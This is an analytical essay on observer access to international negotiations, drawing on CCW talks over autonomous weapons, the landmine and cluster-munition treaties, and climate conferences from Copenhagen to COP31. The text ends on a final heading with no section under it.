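NGOs that cannot get in find workarounds. Betsill and Corell's list of these, which Greenspan quotes in *April 5 Reaction Paper* (2005), includes lurking in corridors, telephoning delegates and searching bins and copy machines for documents. But working from the corridors has limits. When the climate talks closed many of their sessions, Climate Action Network complained in *On The Outside Looking In* (2012) that delegates praised civil society's contribution while keeping it out of the rooms where the real negotiating took place.

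Vikberg asked whether admitting NGOs, business associations and similar groups helps an organisation get things done. He counted the policies that 15 decision-making bodies in eight global organisations adopted between 1975 and 2017, and the groups that attended. For most of the organisations, he could compare two bodies in the same year, when both faced much the same outside pressures. More participation had no general effect. Ten more groups were associated with roughly 4 to 5% more policies where groups could speak, and with 1 to 2% fewer where they could only watch. The gains also shrank, and may have reversed, as the number of groups grew very large.

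Counting policies is a crude measure, because a body that passes many trivial resolutions scores well. Still, the result is relevant to the climate talks, where observers rarely speak. Attending without speaking helps observers report to the public, but it is a poor way to get expertise into a text. An expert who can read the draft and send comments may contribute more than one who can only watch.

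### Lobbyists, money and government fronts

Observers include the coal industry as well as people campaigning against it. Durkee points out that many of the organisations with official consultant status are now trade associations, such as the World Coal Association, whose main purpose is to lobby for their corporate members. This undermines the claim that observers as a group speak for the global public. Opening a room to observers may simply give well-organised companies another place to lobby.

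However, companies can still influence talks that are closed to observers. They can lobby ministries at home before the talks begin, and some have people on national delegations, who can stay when a chair sends out the observers. Canada's delegation to the first climate conference, in 1995, had 27 members, including one from the Canadian Association of Petroleum Producers, one from the Canadian Electrical Association and two from environmental groups. The groups that lose most are probably those with no allies in their own government. Raustiala's check on bias also depends on the industry's critics being present when the industry makes its case. Making observers disclose their clients and funders would help delegates judge what they hear.

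Money is a more difficult problem. Most observers at COP26 came from Western countries. Tallberg and colleagues found that larger NGOs were not consistently more influential, but they surveyed groups that were already involved. They also cite research showing that better-resourced groups are over-represented at trade, climate and biodiversity talks, so money seems to affect mostly who gets into the talks. Organisations too poor to travel, or to answer a survey, hardly appear in the results.

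Reserved places and travel funds, if someone pays for them, would help observers from developing countries attend. Without that support, each extra observer is likely to be European or North American. A developing-country government could reasonably prefer a closed room, where each state has its own seat, to an open one full of other countries' campaigners. Some of those campaigners work on behalf of poorer countries, but they choose which countries to help and on what subjects.

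Some supposed NGOs are fronts that a government funds or controls. Under UN accreditation rules, an NGO should have a representative structure and get its income mainly from members or national affiliates, but Tallberg and colleagues describe the bar as quite low. Böhmelt left organisations that governments fund or control out of his data, so his figures can't be used to estimate how common they are. Government money is a poor test of independence, because many genuine charities and research institutes accept it. A better test is who appoints the leaders and who can overrule them, but that is harder to check from an application form.

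An observer group acting as a front gives little extra information to its government, whose delegates can attend anyway. The group can take up speaking time and scarce seats, praise the government's record, and make critics from the same country nervous about who is listening. These are good reasons to screen observers more carefully and let them submit comments in confidence, but weaker reasons to close the meeting, which would exclude the critics too and leave the sponsoring government at the table.

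## Arms talks: does a breakdown close the talks or open them?

Since 2023, a dispute over whether observers may speak has stopped the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) from adopting the rules or agenda at three of their main meetings. But in earlier deadlocks, when members could not agree to ban landmines and later cluster munitions, some of them wrote treaties outside the convention and gave campaigners a bigger part in the talks.

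### The convention and its observers

The CCW is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons thought to cause needless suffering or to harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its rules on particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary weapons, are in separate protocols, and a state can join some without joining others. The treaty's 128 parties normally meet every November, hold a bigger review conference about every five years, and decide by consensus.

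Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts has met under the convention to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The group cannot adopt a treaty. It reports to the parties, who give it a mandate setting out what it may work on and by when. Campaigners care a great deal about single words in the mandate, because a group told to "negotiate" a protocol is writing binding law, while a group told to "consider" the subject may never write any.

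The convention's rules of procedure have a chapter on observers, who include the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), UN agencies, the European Union (which has attended since the first review conference in 1995), and NGOs such as Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. Observers had trouble staying in the room even before Russia began to block the rules. In *States adopt vacuous CCW report on killer robots*, Stop Killer Robots complains that the November 2022 meeting forced civil society out before the parties adopted the experts' report. That meeting had held formal sessions, so a breakdown over the rules cannot explain why the campaigners had to leave.

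### 2023: a whole meeting in informal mode

The parties set aside three days for their 2023 meeting. On the first day, they only had to confirm the rules of procedure, which is normally a formality. Russia refused unless observers spoke only in informal mode. Varella and Acheson (2023), in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*, name 22 delegations that defended the existing practice, including the United States and Britain. Russia rejected several proposals from the chair, Federico Villegas of Argentina. After a full day of this, the parties ran the whole meeting in informal mode. *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* called this unprecedented. Reaching Critical Will, which published both accounts, is the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation and wants a treaty.

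Russia got roughly what it had asked for, since observers, like everyone else, could now speak only informally. But the EU still spoke, and was among the delegations that condemned Russia's use of landmines and other explosives in Ukraine or expressed concern about it. The ICRC also spoke, about landmines and bombing in populated areas.

On the last day, the parties turned to the draft report of the meeting and made the observers leave. They also discussed the expert group's new mandate only behind closed doors, at times so late that the building's energy-saving system reportedly switched off the lights. Observers could therefore attend and speak during the general debate, but not once delegates began drafting. Varella and Acheson do not say whether anyone showed observers the draft. Observers could report the mandate once it was agreed, but not who had argued for which words.

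Working in informal mode did not stop the parties from formally adopting a final report that contained the new mandate (CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, *Final report*, 2025). Under the mandate, the experts were to work out, by consensus, the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", preferably before the end of 2025. Varella and Acheson thought the wording gave an illusion of moving towards negotiations.

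### 2024: Russia's conditions

According to Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, Russia offered a year later to confirm the rules if non-governmental organisations could attend only the official plenaries, submit papers, and make one statement each. They would have to speak in a special segment after states had finished with every substantive item, and "only in a nonpoliticized manner". Russia argued that the chapter on observers was vague and that observers had politicised earlier meetings.

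Austria replied that any state can already raise a point of order against a speaker who strays, so the new limits went much further than the problem required. Germany doubted that an annual meeting had the power to reinterpret the rules so heavily, since doing so came close to amending them. Niger, which suffers from the weapons the convention covers, said it had hoped to talk about substance. After several hours of closed consultations, the chair announced that the parties could not confirm the rules, and the meeting again went ahead in informal mode.

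Observers did better in the informal debate than they would have under Russia's terms, which would have allowed each group a single statement at the end, after delegates had heard one another. States that refused those terms gave up the formal meeting but preserved the observers' chance to speak. Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and the ICRC all spoke in the informal debate, and Varella reports the views of Article 36, a British disarmament group, on four subjects, including autonomous weapons and the exploding pagers in Lebanon.

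The observers did lose access to the room during the hours when delegates discussed observers' rights. They also lost most of the record, and Varella warns that her report does not cover every position. The parties lost time, as the argument took up nearly all of one of the three days and delegations rushed through their statements on the second day. France, Italy, Ukraine and the United States also regretted that two related meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war, held earlier that week, had not reached matters of substance.

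### 2025: thirty-one minutes

By September 2025 three regional groups of states had told the convention's support staff that they could not find anyone to chair that year's meeting. In October the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, nominated Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero of Uganda. His nomination was conditional on the meeting being cut from three days to one, dealing only with the decisions needed to keep the convention running in 2026, and having no general debate. The parties agreed by a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects in writing before a deadline.

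The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Varella (2025) in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, or roughly 3% of the three UN working days (about 18 hours) originally planned. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2025 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2025) lists two speakers, the chair and the United States.

The meeting was formal and open, and observers had lost almost none of their official access. The public report lists the EU, the ICRC, two UN bodies and seven academic and non-governmental organisations as participants, and the EU and the ICRC were among those who submitted the 19 working papers. But nobody, including governments, could make a general statement, so attending was of little value. Varella thought it unsurprising that states were reluctant to preside after years of procedural obstruction. If that is right, the dispute over observers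 damaged the talks in 2025 even though nobody had to raise it.

Brazil read out a statement to the expert group on behalf of the 42 states that wanted to start negotiating a text on autonomous weapons. Two months later, those states had to put their position in a working paper instead.

### The expert group's separate consultations

The expert group also limited access, but not because of a breakdown. In 2024 its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, was revising a "rolling text", a draft that changes after each round of discussion. Between official sessions, the group held separate informal consultations for the parties and for observers. At the November 2024 meeting, Human Rights Watch regretted the split, and Ireland and Mexico urged the group to make its work between sessions fully inclusive. But the separate consultations continued until January 2026, and some evening meetings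 at the group's March 2026 session were also closed.

Separate consultations let observers comment on a draft without hearing the delegates discuss it. Governments don't hear the observers' answers to their objections unless the chair passes them on, so the chair decides how much outside advice governments receive. Observers might get more of the chair's attention in their own meeting than in two minutes at the end of the delegates' meeting. It is hard to tell whether they did in this case, because nobody can compare these consultations with open ones on the same text.

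Campaigners could still talk to delegates in the corridors and at lunchtime. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed a Stop Killer Robots side event on 4 March 2026 for states to reflect on a decade of work. Side events let observers speak to any delegates who come, but those delegates probably agree with them already.

The group finished its work in the first week of September 2026 and adopted a report by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not fully reflect the progress made, but judged it a sufficient basis for negotiations. Løvold was harsher, calling it heavily watered down, mostly by the United States and Russia. Those two governments took part in every kind of meeting the group held, so the separate consultations are unlikely to be the main reason for the weak text.

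### November 2026: the blocked agenda

The Seventh Review Conference, which was to decide what came next, opened on 16 November 2026. Two smaller CCW conferences, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, had met on the Thursday and Friday before. Løvold reports that both ended without adopting an agenda because Russia had attached conditions about observers. Observers would speak only in one segment at the end of the day and only "in a non-politicised manner", and the whole segment would stop if any party complained of a breach. Ireland, speaking for the EU's members, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany and others objected that one delegation would take over the powers of the conference president. Britain said that putting observers last implied they had nothing to add. The United States, which agreed with Russia about the treaty, also objected.

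The rule was aimed mainly at the EU, which had often used its time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. A Russian representative complained that the EU had "continued to abuse its status as an observer". The rule also affected NGOs and the Red Cross, although it was not aimed at them.

A year earlier the parties, including Russia, had recommended a provisional agenda for the conference without trouble. On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda's adoption, which was only the third item of business, and the conference continued informally to get around the veto.

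Accounts of what observers lost in 2026 are patchier than for the earlier years. Arete News took its photograph of the Swiss president, Julian Thöni, from UN Web TV's broadcast of the opening session, but Løvold's newsletter then reported that the talks had gone "off camera". *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report that Russia kept out observers, including the EU. Løvold describes a closed-door meeting at the drafting stage, but also quotes what Pakistan told the conference on Tuesday. His account fits a week like that of 2023, when observers were present for the debate and shut out of the drafting. Politico's report suggests a wider exclusion, though the two accounts may describe different days.

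Observers lost access to the drafting room, and with it the chance to respond while the wording could still change, but they did not completely lose access to the text. On Friday evening, while delegates were still inside, The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that they were considering a non-binding deal. By Saturday afternoon Løvold, who works for the pro-treaty group Lex International, had published an almost hour-by-hour account of the changes in wording, including what was on the screen at two in the morning. Closing the room therefore gave delegates very little secrecy.

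### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Before the conference began, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed opening negotiations, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The week's talks centred on a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Løvold says a clear majority backed it early on, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. The United States asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

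Løvold's account of the drafting runs as follows:

| Time | Wording on the table |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Brackets around the main parts, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
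| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument presumed to become a protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument |

The change from "protocol" to "instrument" probably mattered more than Russia's refusal of "negotiate", which got the headlines. A CCW protocol binds the states that join it, while an instrument can be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. The majority gave up "protocol" some time before two in the morning, and by then, as Løvold points out, the text was no longer a mandate for a treaty. Russia then removed "negotiate" as well, and with it the only mention of prohibitions. Its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had not authorised negotiations of any kind.

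"Elaborate" is a stronger word than it sounds. In 2019 the UN General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced one. That mandate specified a convention, however, while the 2026 decision refers only to an instrument. The 2026 decision still goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for the elements of an instrument, because the parties are now to produce the instrument itself by 2028.

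The parties agreed to write something by consensus and left its legal force open, and reports of the outcome differ mostly in how they weigh these two facts. The Associated Press wrote that the conference had extended discussions for two more years. Stanciuc writes, citing Politico, that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument and, citing NPR, that the rules could turn out binding or optional. Løvold thinks a later CCW meeting could still adopt the result as a binding protocol, if nobody blocks it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The Associated Press and Løvold quote only fragments of the decision, so the exact terms in the official final document matter more than any of these summaries.

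### Did the dispute close the room?

The earlier years make it hard to believe that a breakdown in November 2026 pushed the talks behind closed doors, where the treaty failed. In 2022 campaigners had to leave a meeting that had formal sessions, and the expert group split its consultations while its rules were in force. The climate talks also send observers out of drafting groups when nothing has gone wrong. Delegates at the review conference would probably have drafted the mandate in a closed room even if Russia had let the agenda through on Monday.

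The dispute probably took up time, as it had in 2023 and 2024, and it may also explain why the cameras were turned off. It also gave Russia leverage, since other states needed its consent to resume normal business, but nothing in these accounts shows that any state conceded on the wording of the mandate in return.

Resentment of the EU explains Russia's demand better than a wish to stall the treaty does, though Russia may also have welcomed the delay. It opposed new law, and a conference that argues about procedure for five days cannot adopt a mandate. But the same demand also held up the two November meetings on mines and explosive remnants, where no mandate on autonomous weapons was at stake, and it dates back to at least 2023. Russia also didn't need a procedural dispute to block the mandate, because consensus already let it reject the mandate directly, which it did on Saturday morning.

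Opening the room to observers probably would not have saved the treaty. Russia had said in front of observers in 2024 that existing law was enough, so it had little to hide. If its delegation really had no authority to accept the word "negotiate", the presence of observers would not have changed that.

Closing the room may have made a bigger difference to the other governments. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, while France wanted a "hybrid document" and Germany an "international instrument". Several of these governments had publicly defended the observers' right to speak. In an open drafting session, observers could have reported which governments asked to put which passages in brackets, the mark for disputed text. In a closed one, a government that wanted a weaker text could let Russia take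 the blame, and the public has only anonymous diplomats' accounts. Supporters of a treaty also softened their positions in private in the final hours, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico, because they feared leaving with nothing.

Defenders of closed-door talks could fairly claim this as a success. Delegates made concessions in private and reached an agreement, on the same weekend that the climate conference in Antalya failed to agree on its main text. But the agreement mostly gave supporters of a treaty the right to keep talking.

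### Landmines and cluster munitions

Løvold concluded that states serious about the problem would have to pursue rules elsewhere. Varella and Acheson had said the same in 2023. The day before the conference opened, Løvold reported a similar call from Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross. She wanted Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, both of which began with a failure in the CCW.

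The convention's first review conference, in 1995 and 1996, tightened the rules on anti-personnel mines but did not ban them. In October 1996 Canada hosted a meeting in Ottawa of governments that wanted to go further. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a ban. Austria drafted a text, the supporters negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa that December. This became known as the Ottawa process.

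Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many of the bombs don't explode until someone picks them up. In November 2006 the CCW's third review conference could not agree to negotiate a treaty on them. Norway immediately announced its own talks, which became known as the Oslo process. In February 2007, 46 governments committed in Oslo to finishing a treaty by the end of 2008, and 107 adopted one in Dublin in May 2008.

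Campaigners had much better access in the landmine and cluster munition talks than in the CCW. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines had a seat at the 1997 negotiations and could speak, though not vote. The Cluster Munition Coalition had a similar position in Dublin. The conference rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, so no single government could hold up the talks to silence a critic. Host governments also had reason to want campaigners there, because they were trying to shame reluctant states into joining and the campaigners brought publicity, survivors and field evidence.

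Even in this friendly forum, campaigners lost some access near the end. In Dublin the Irish president of the conference settled several of the hardest questions through private consultations and then presented a package. But the campaigners had already argued their case in the earlier sessions and knew the text, and they were dealing with governments that mostly shared their aim.

These two cases are famous because they worked, so they do not show that a breakdown tends to open talks up. The CCW also failed on incendiary weapons, and nobody started a new process. Russia blocked an agenda item on them in 2021, and the annual reports of 2022 and 2023 did not mention them. In 2024 nine states, including Austria and Mexico, were still asking for informal consultations inside the convention. That breakdown led to neither closed talks nor open ones. A change of forum seems to need at least one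 government prepared to host and pay for the talks, and enough others willing to sign without the big powers.

### The General Assembly

The UN General Assembly offers a less drastic change of forum. It decides by vote, and its members include more than 60 states that have not joined the CCW. In late 2024 it called for informal consultations on autonomous weapons, which took place in New York in May 2025. Observers, including NGOs, could attend and take part. These informal talks gave more people access than the formal body in Geneva did.

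The consultations could also cover more ground than the expert group, which had concentrated on the laws of war. Ireland welcomed them as a chance to discuss other concerns. At the November 2024 meeting, New Zealand and Austria said they would complement the expert group and make the work more inclusive. Others were wary. In Varella's report, 14 states, including China, India, Israel, France, Britain and the United States, called the CCW the right or most appropriate forum. Stop Killer Robots said that a small number of states, most with an interest in developing the weapons, had worked to weaken the resolution that set up the consultations.

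Two days of consultations could not produce a treaty, and they had no mandate to do so. The Assembly could take the next step by majority vote, as it did when it launched the talks that led to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. In autumn 2026, 163 states voted there for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, with five against and nine abstaining. But some states that vote for such a resolution would hesitate to sign a treaty that their main ally rejects.

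### What leaving costs

The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. The United States took part in the final landmine negotiations in Oslo, but refused to sign after the others rejected the exceptions it asked for, including one for its mines in South Korea. Every nuclear-armed state stayed out of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

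A treaty can still affect governments that never sign it. The United States has used almost no anti-personnel mines since 1991. But it sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, so the effect was weak once a war made the weapons useful. Members can also leave. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025, and by early 2026 Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had left the landmine treaty. All five are worried about Russia, which has joined neither treaty.

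The choice between a strong treaty with few members and a weak agreement that binds everyone depends partly on what share of the weapons the treaty's members hold and how likely consensus is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the treaty would cut the harm from the weapons it covers by 60%, but its members hold only 20% of those weapons. It would cut the total harm by 12%. Suppose also that the weak agreement would cut the total harm by 10%, but there is only a 50% chance that consensus will ever produce it. Its expected reduction is then 5%, and the strong treaty has the larger expected reduction unless the states outside it hold more than about 92% of the weapons. If the weak agreement were certain, that threshold would fall to about 83%.

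For landmines, the strong treaty probably passes this test, because dozens of ordinary armies used them and many gave them up. Autonomous weapons are a harder case because a few countries do most of the development, and several of them resisted binding rules in Geneva. A treaty without them might cover only a small share of the weapons. It could still discourage exports or stop other armies from buying, but the numbers don't measure those effects.

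The choice between forums is also less clear-cut than the example suggests, because one forum affects the other. Once under way, the Oslo process got the CCW's members, including the big powers, to negotiate on cluster munitions after years of refusing. In 2011 those talks produced a draft that was weaker than the Oslo ban but had American support. About 50 states rejected it, many of them because they had already accepted the full ban and did not want a lower standard beside it.

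At the 2024 meeting in Geneva, Brazil answered that having all the major players present is an advantage but not an absolute value, and should not become an excuse for indefinite delay. That was a reasonable position after a decade of talks, and the 2026 decision strengthens it. The move would give outside experts a much better chance of improving the text, but the governments that most need their advice would not be there to hear it.

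## Climate and plastics talks: does closing the room produce agreement?

Delegates at the 2026 weapons conference finished their text behind closed doors and agreed on very little, but one conference cannot show whether privacy helped. The climate talks allow a better comparison because mostly the same governments have met almost every year since 1995 under mostly the same rules, while presidencies have run the last days very differently.

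### The 2011 conclusion

The climate convention specifies who may attend the conference but does not mention the smaller meetings where delegates write the text. In 1998 the parties adopted a rule that lets observers into contact groups unless a third of the parties object, but they made no such rule for informal consultations.

In June 2011 the parties, meeting as the Subsidiary Body for Implementation, partly filled this gap by recommending that when an agenda item has no contact group, at least the first and last informal meetings may be open to observers. In the same conclusion they recognised parties' right to keep informal meetings closed.

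Observers take the words "at least" to mean that the first and last meetings are the minimum, and that a chair should open the ones in between unless there is a reason not to. *#KeepUsInTheRoom*, published in ECO, Climate Action Network's newsletter at the talks, calls the conclusion "a floor for observer participation, not a ceiling". A chair who wants privacy can rely instead on the second half of the conclusion. On that reading, parties have a right to closed meetings, so the two open ones are a courtesy and observers have no claim to more. The parties did not specify how many of them must invoke the right, and in practice one party is enough.

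ECO also cited the convention's instruction to encourage the widest participation "in this process", including by NGOs. This supports its case less than it appears to, because the instruction comes from an article about education, training and public awareness, and "this process" refers to those activities.

### Copenhagen and Cancún

The 2009 Copenhagen climate conference is the usual example of how secrecy can ruin a negotiation. Denmark, which presided, had drafted its own text, which leaked on the second day. Lumumba Di-Aping, the Sudanese diplomat who chaired the main group of developing countries (the G77 and China), called it "an extremely dangerous document for developing countries" and a violation of transparency.

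Yvo de Boer, then head of the climate secretariat, replied that Di-Aping had been present when the text circulated. He said Denmark had consulted governments all year and, just before the conference, had shown several texts to a small group that included Di-Aping, according to International Business Times. But Di-Aping's presence did not give the other 130 or so members of his bloc access to the text. A representative who sees a draft in confidence may not be free to share it.

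In the last days of the Copenhagen conference, the venue could not hold everyone who had registered, and the secretariat cut NGO access from thousands of people to a few hundred at most. The leaders of fewer than 30 countries took over the drafting, and the United States settled the final terms with China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Barack Obama announced the deal to the press before most delegations had seen it. In the closing plenary, several governments, including Bolivia, Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan and Tuvalu, refused to adopt the Copenhagen Accord. The conference only "took note" of it, which gave it no standing as a decision.

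A year later in Cancún, the Mexican presidency did much of this differently. Patricia Espinosa, the foreign minister, promised repeatedly that there was no secret Mexican text. She kept consultations open to any party and asked pairs of ministers, one from a developed and one from a developing country, to work on the hardest subjects. When her text appeared on the last afternoon, delegates gave her a standing ovation. Bolivia objected, but Espinosa declared the text adopted, saying that consensus did not give one country a veto.

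Kai Monheim's book *How Effective Negotiation Management Promotes Multilateral Cooperation* (2015) compares these two conferences, along with talks on trade and biosafety. Monheim argues that agreement is more likely if the process is transparent and includes everyone, the organisers are competent, and delegates trust the person presiding. The two conferences make a good comparison because governments' interests changed little in the twelve months between them, so a large difference in outcome must have another cause.

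But three other things changed between Copenhagen and Cancún. Expectations were far lower, and nobody was waiting for a complete new treaty. Delegates also had the Copenhagen Accord to work from. The Cancún Agreements took over its main elements, including the 2°C limit and the promise of $100 billion a year in climate finance, so a small closed meeting had already written much of what the more open process adopted. Finally, Espinosa was bolder than the Danes in declaring consensus. She did so over Bolivia's objection, which under a strict reading of consensus would have left Cancún without an agreement too.

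At Cancún, Mexico was open with other governments but not especially open to observers. The side events and most NGO activity took place in a separate complex, a bus ride from the hotel where delegates negotiated.

### Bonn, October 2015, and Paris

The disagreement over the 2011 conclusion came to a head in Bonn, at the last session before the Paris conference. Short of time, delegates had split their draft among nine small "spin-off" groups. Japan's delegate, Hideaki Mizukoshi, said that "real negotiations cannot happen in front of the public" and that if observers came in, delegates would need another group for the real work. South Africa's ambassador, speaking for the G77 and China, answered that those who wanted observers in the room were real diplomats too. Mexico and Malaysia said observers were the reason for much of what negotiators did. The co-chairs, Daniel Reifsnyder and Ahmed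 Djoghlaf, ruled that parties could keep informal discussions closed unless everyone agreed to open them, according to Down To Earth (2015). Observers could attend only the stocktaking sessions at the start and end of each day.

The co-chairs had in effect made the first and last meetings the most that observers could attend. They said the parties had agreed to this process in Doha in 2012, but ECO replied that the parties had not discussed observers there.

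By ECO's count, 135 of the 195 parties wanted observers admitted, but one government's objection was enough to keep them out because the spin-off groups counted as informal. If the groups had been contact groups, 65 parties would have had to object, and only 60 parties were not among the 135. The co-chairs could still have closed the groups on their own authority, but they would have had to take responsibility for the decision.

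ECO reported that observers spent the next three days in the basement of the conference centre, getting news third- or fourth-hand. The closure also angered governments. Rowling reports in *Row over transparency as climate talks told to 'get serious'* that Seyni Nafo of Mali, who spoke for the African countries, said he would urge developing nations to break off the talks if observers could not follow them. Gita Parihar of Friends of the Earth found the EU's silence "particularly mystifying", since the EU is legally obliged to promote public participation.

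Closing the groups to observers did not produce agreement in Bonn. The draft grew from 20 pages to more than 50 during the week and was still full of disputed passages on Friday. Much of the growth came from developing countries restoring proposals that the co-chairs had cut before the session, and they did not drop those proposals once the groups were closed. Observers also told Rowling that shutting them out had not sped anything up, because delegates had made little progress by Wednesday morning, but the co-chairs had closed the groups only on Tuesday, so it was too early to tell.

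Seven weeks later the parties adopted the Paris Agreement. The closed groups in Bonn had produced a longer list of options, but the parties reached the deal in Paris, where the French presidency combined private and public meetings. Ministers and heads of delegation bargained in rooms without observers. Between rounds, Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister, reported to a committee of all the parties whose sessions observers could follow. France published new drafts on 9 and 10 December and the final text on the 12th, so every delegation could see how the text was changing. The politics were also unusually favourable, since the United States and China had announced joint climate plans a year earlier and more than 180 countries had already submitted national pledges.

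When delegates began writing the detailed rules for the Paris Agreement, the secretariat admitted two representatives per constituency to each informal session, or 18 people for all nine constituencies. ECO complained that this left out 99% of observers, only six months after parties had reaffirmed the "fundamental value" of observers' participation. It considered two seats per constituency an improvement only over having no access at all.

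### Glasgow

The restrictions at COP26 in 2021 came from the pandemic. Only four observers from environmental groups got into the negotiations on the first two days (Worley, 2021, *At COP 26, civil society groups fear exclusion from negotiations*). Sébastien Duyck, a lawyer with the Center for International Environmental Law, called this a "quasi ban". The organisers had lifted it by the third day, though he said observers still had trouble getting into some rooms. Remote access was also limited. A researcher complained that only registered participants in Glasgow could watch the webcast of one finance event. Alok Sharma, the conference president, blamed health measures and logistics, and said governments had discussed a ticketing system for observers but felt it was not the right approach.

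This is the only case here in which the room closed for reasons unrelated to how hard the talks were, so it comes closest to a natural experiment. But the closure lasted only two days, at the start of a two-week conference, when delegates were mostly organising their work. The parties adopted the Glasgow Climate Pact ten days after observers regained access.

The last dispute at the Glasgow climate talks took place in front of everyone, in the closing plenary. After private talks among a few large economies, India asked to "phase down" coal power instead of phasing it out. Mexico and Switzerland protested that other countries had had no part in the change, but did not block it. The small group got its way, unlike the one in Copenhagen, partly because it was changing two words in a text that everyone else had already seen and accepted.

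After complaints from Glasgow, the UNFCCC secretariat reviewed how it treats observers. It invited more than 3,000 organisations to express interest, heard from 304, held 20 focus groups and drew up about 300 possible actions. By its own figures, registered observers rose about 70%, from 10,270 at COP26 to more than 17,500 at COP28, yet many still reported feeling shut out, so numbers were not the main problem. More people competed for the same side events and meeting rooms, which favoured organisations with money. The three solutions it thought most worth funding were better virtual participation, a separate zone for pavilions and events, and training for observers, none of which gets an observer into a drafting group. The secretariat acknowledged that the review had no direct bearing on the negotiations, since only the parties can change the rules for the negotiations.

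### How the last days of COP31 went

At COP31 in Antalya, the presidency began with an unusually open process but still failed to get its main text, a cover decision. This is a political text that pulls together the conference's messages and often covers subjects that are not on the agenda. Murat Kurum, Turkey's environment minister, was the conference president, and Chris Bowen, Australia's climate minister, presided over the negotiations. Presidencies have sometimes announced a cover decision only halfway through a conference or produced a draft in the last few days. Kurum and Bowen announced theirs in October and consulted every negotiating group (Tavera and Parra, 2026, *El fracaso de Antalya*).

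The consultations on 10 and 11 November were private, but the COP31 Presidency published a *Summary of Reflections Expressed by Parties During Consultations* (2026), which lists ideas without naming the countries behind them or showing how much support each had. Governments then sent in 45 submissions, totalling more than 500 pages, on behalf of over 160 countries, according to UNFCCC's *Transcript of COP31 press conference with COP31 President of Negotiations* (2026). Outsiders could therefore see the draft and a record of the arguments, but not who had made each argument.

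The first draft, published on 16 November, had 144 paragraphs. Carbon Brief's *First draft cover decision lands at COP31* (2026) described it as a grab-bag that included items with no chance of being agreed. One paragraph would have begun work on new emission targets for developed countries under the Kyoto Protocol, the largely defunct 1997 treaty. Bowen told reporters that the presidency could not simply ignore what some parties had asked for, and that anything without consensus would be removed later.

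María Fernanda Souza, Uruguay's chief negotiator, thought the breadth of the consultations caused the problem, because every party put forward everything it considered necessary. A government lost nothing by asking for something, and gained a demand it could trade away later. Stela Herschmann of Brazil's Climate Observatory told Tavera and Parra that nobody had asked for a cover decision and that it took time away from the negotiating rooms.

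The presidency then cut the text heavily. It had promised a second draft for the evening of 18 November and published it the next day, with 80 paragraphs, according to Carbon Brief's *NEW: Second draft ‘cover decision’ at COP31* (2026). The draft no longer mentioned fossil fuels or included the goal of $120 billion a year for adaptation. The EU and its allies lost what they wanted most, as did many developing countries.

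From then until the early hours of Sunday 22 November, delegates waited without new texts. Late on Friday, Kurum told a plenary that "very little distance remains", and Bowen spoke of a spirit of goodwill, according to Xinhua's *COP31 closing session concludes, outcome document expected over weekend* (2026). On the Monday, Bowen had promised that no one would be left out. On Saturday evening, by Chatterjee and Kung's account, the EU and some small island and least developed countries went to the presidency and said they would reject any outcome without a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels. Negotiators from other developing-country groups then met the Australians, and afterwards the G77 and China met the Turkish side. They asked to see the texts and asked that nothing be included without consensus. One of them warned the presidency not to assume that a whole group supported the roadmap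 because a few of its members had come with the EU.

The developing-country groups got a hearing on the last night, but apparently had to ask for it. If this account is right, the presidency had replaced an open process with separate conversations, and delegates spent the time guessing who else it had met. The account rests on unnamed sources, but readers can easily confirm the gap in the texts from the publication dates.

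The final version had 98 paragraphs. Delegates held one more huddle on it after its release, and the last plenary began on Sunday afternoon, when many had already left and the presidency risked losing its quorum. Kurum closed the conference at 19:33, almost 50 hours late.

### A public plenary after a private failure

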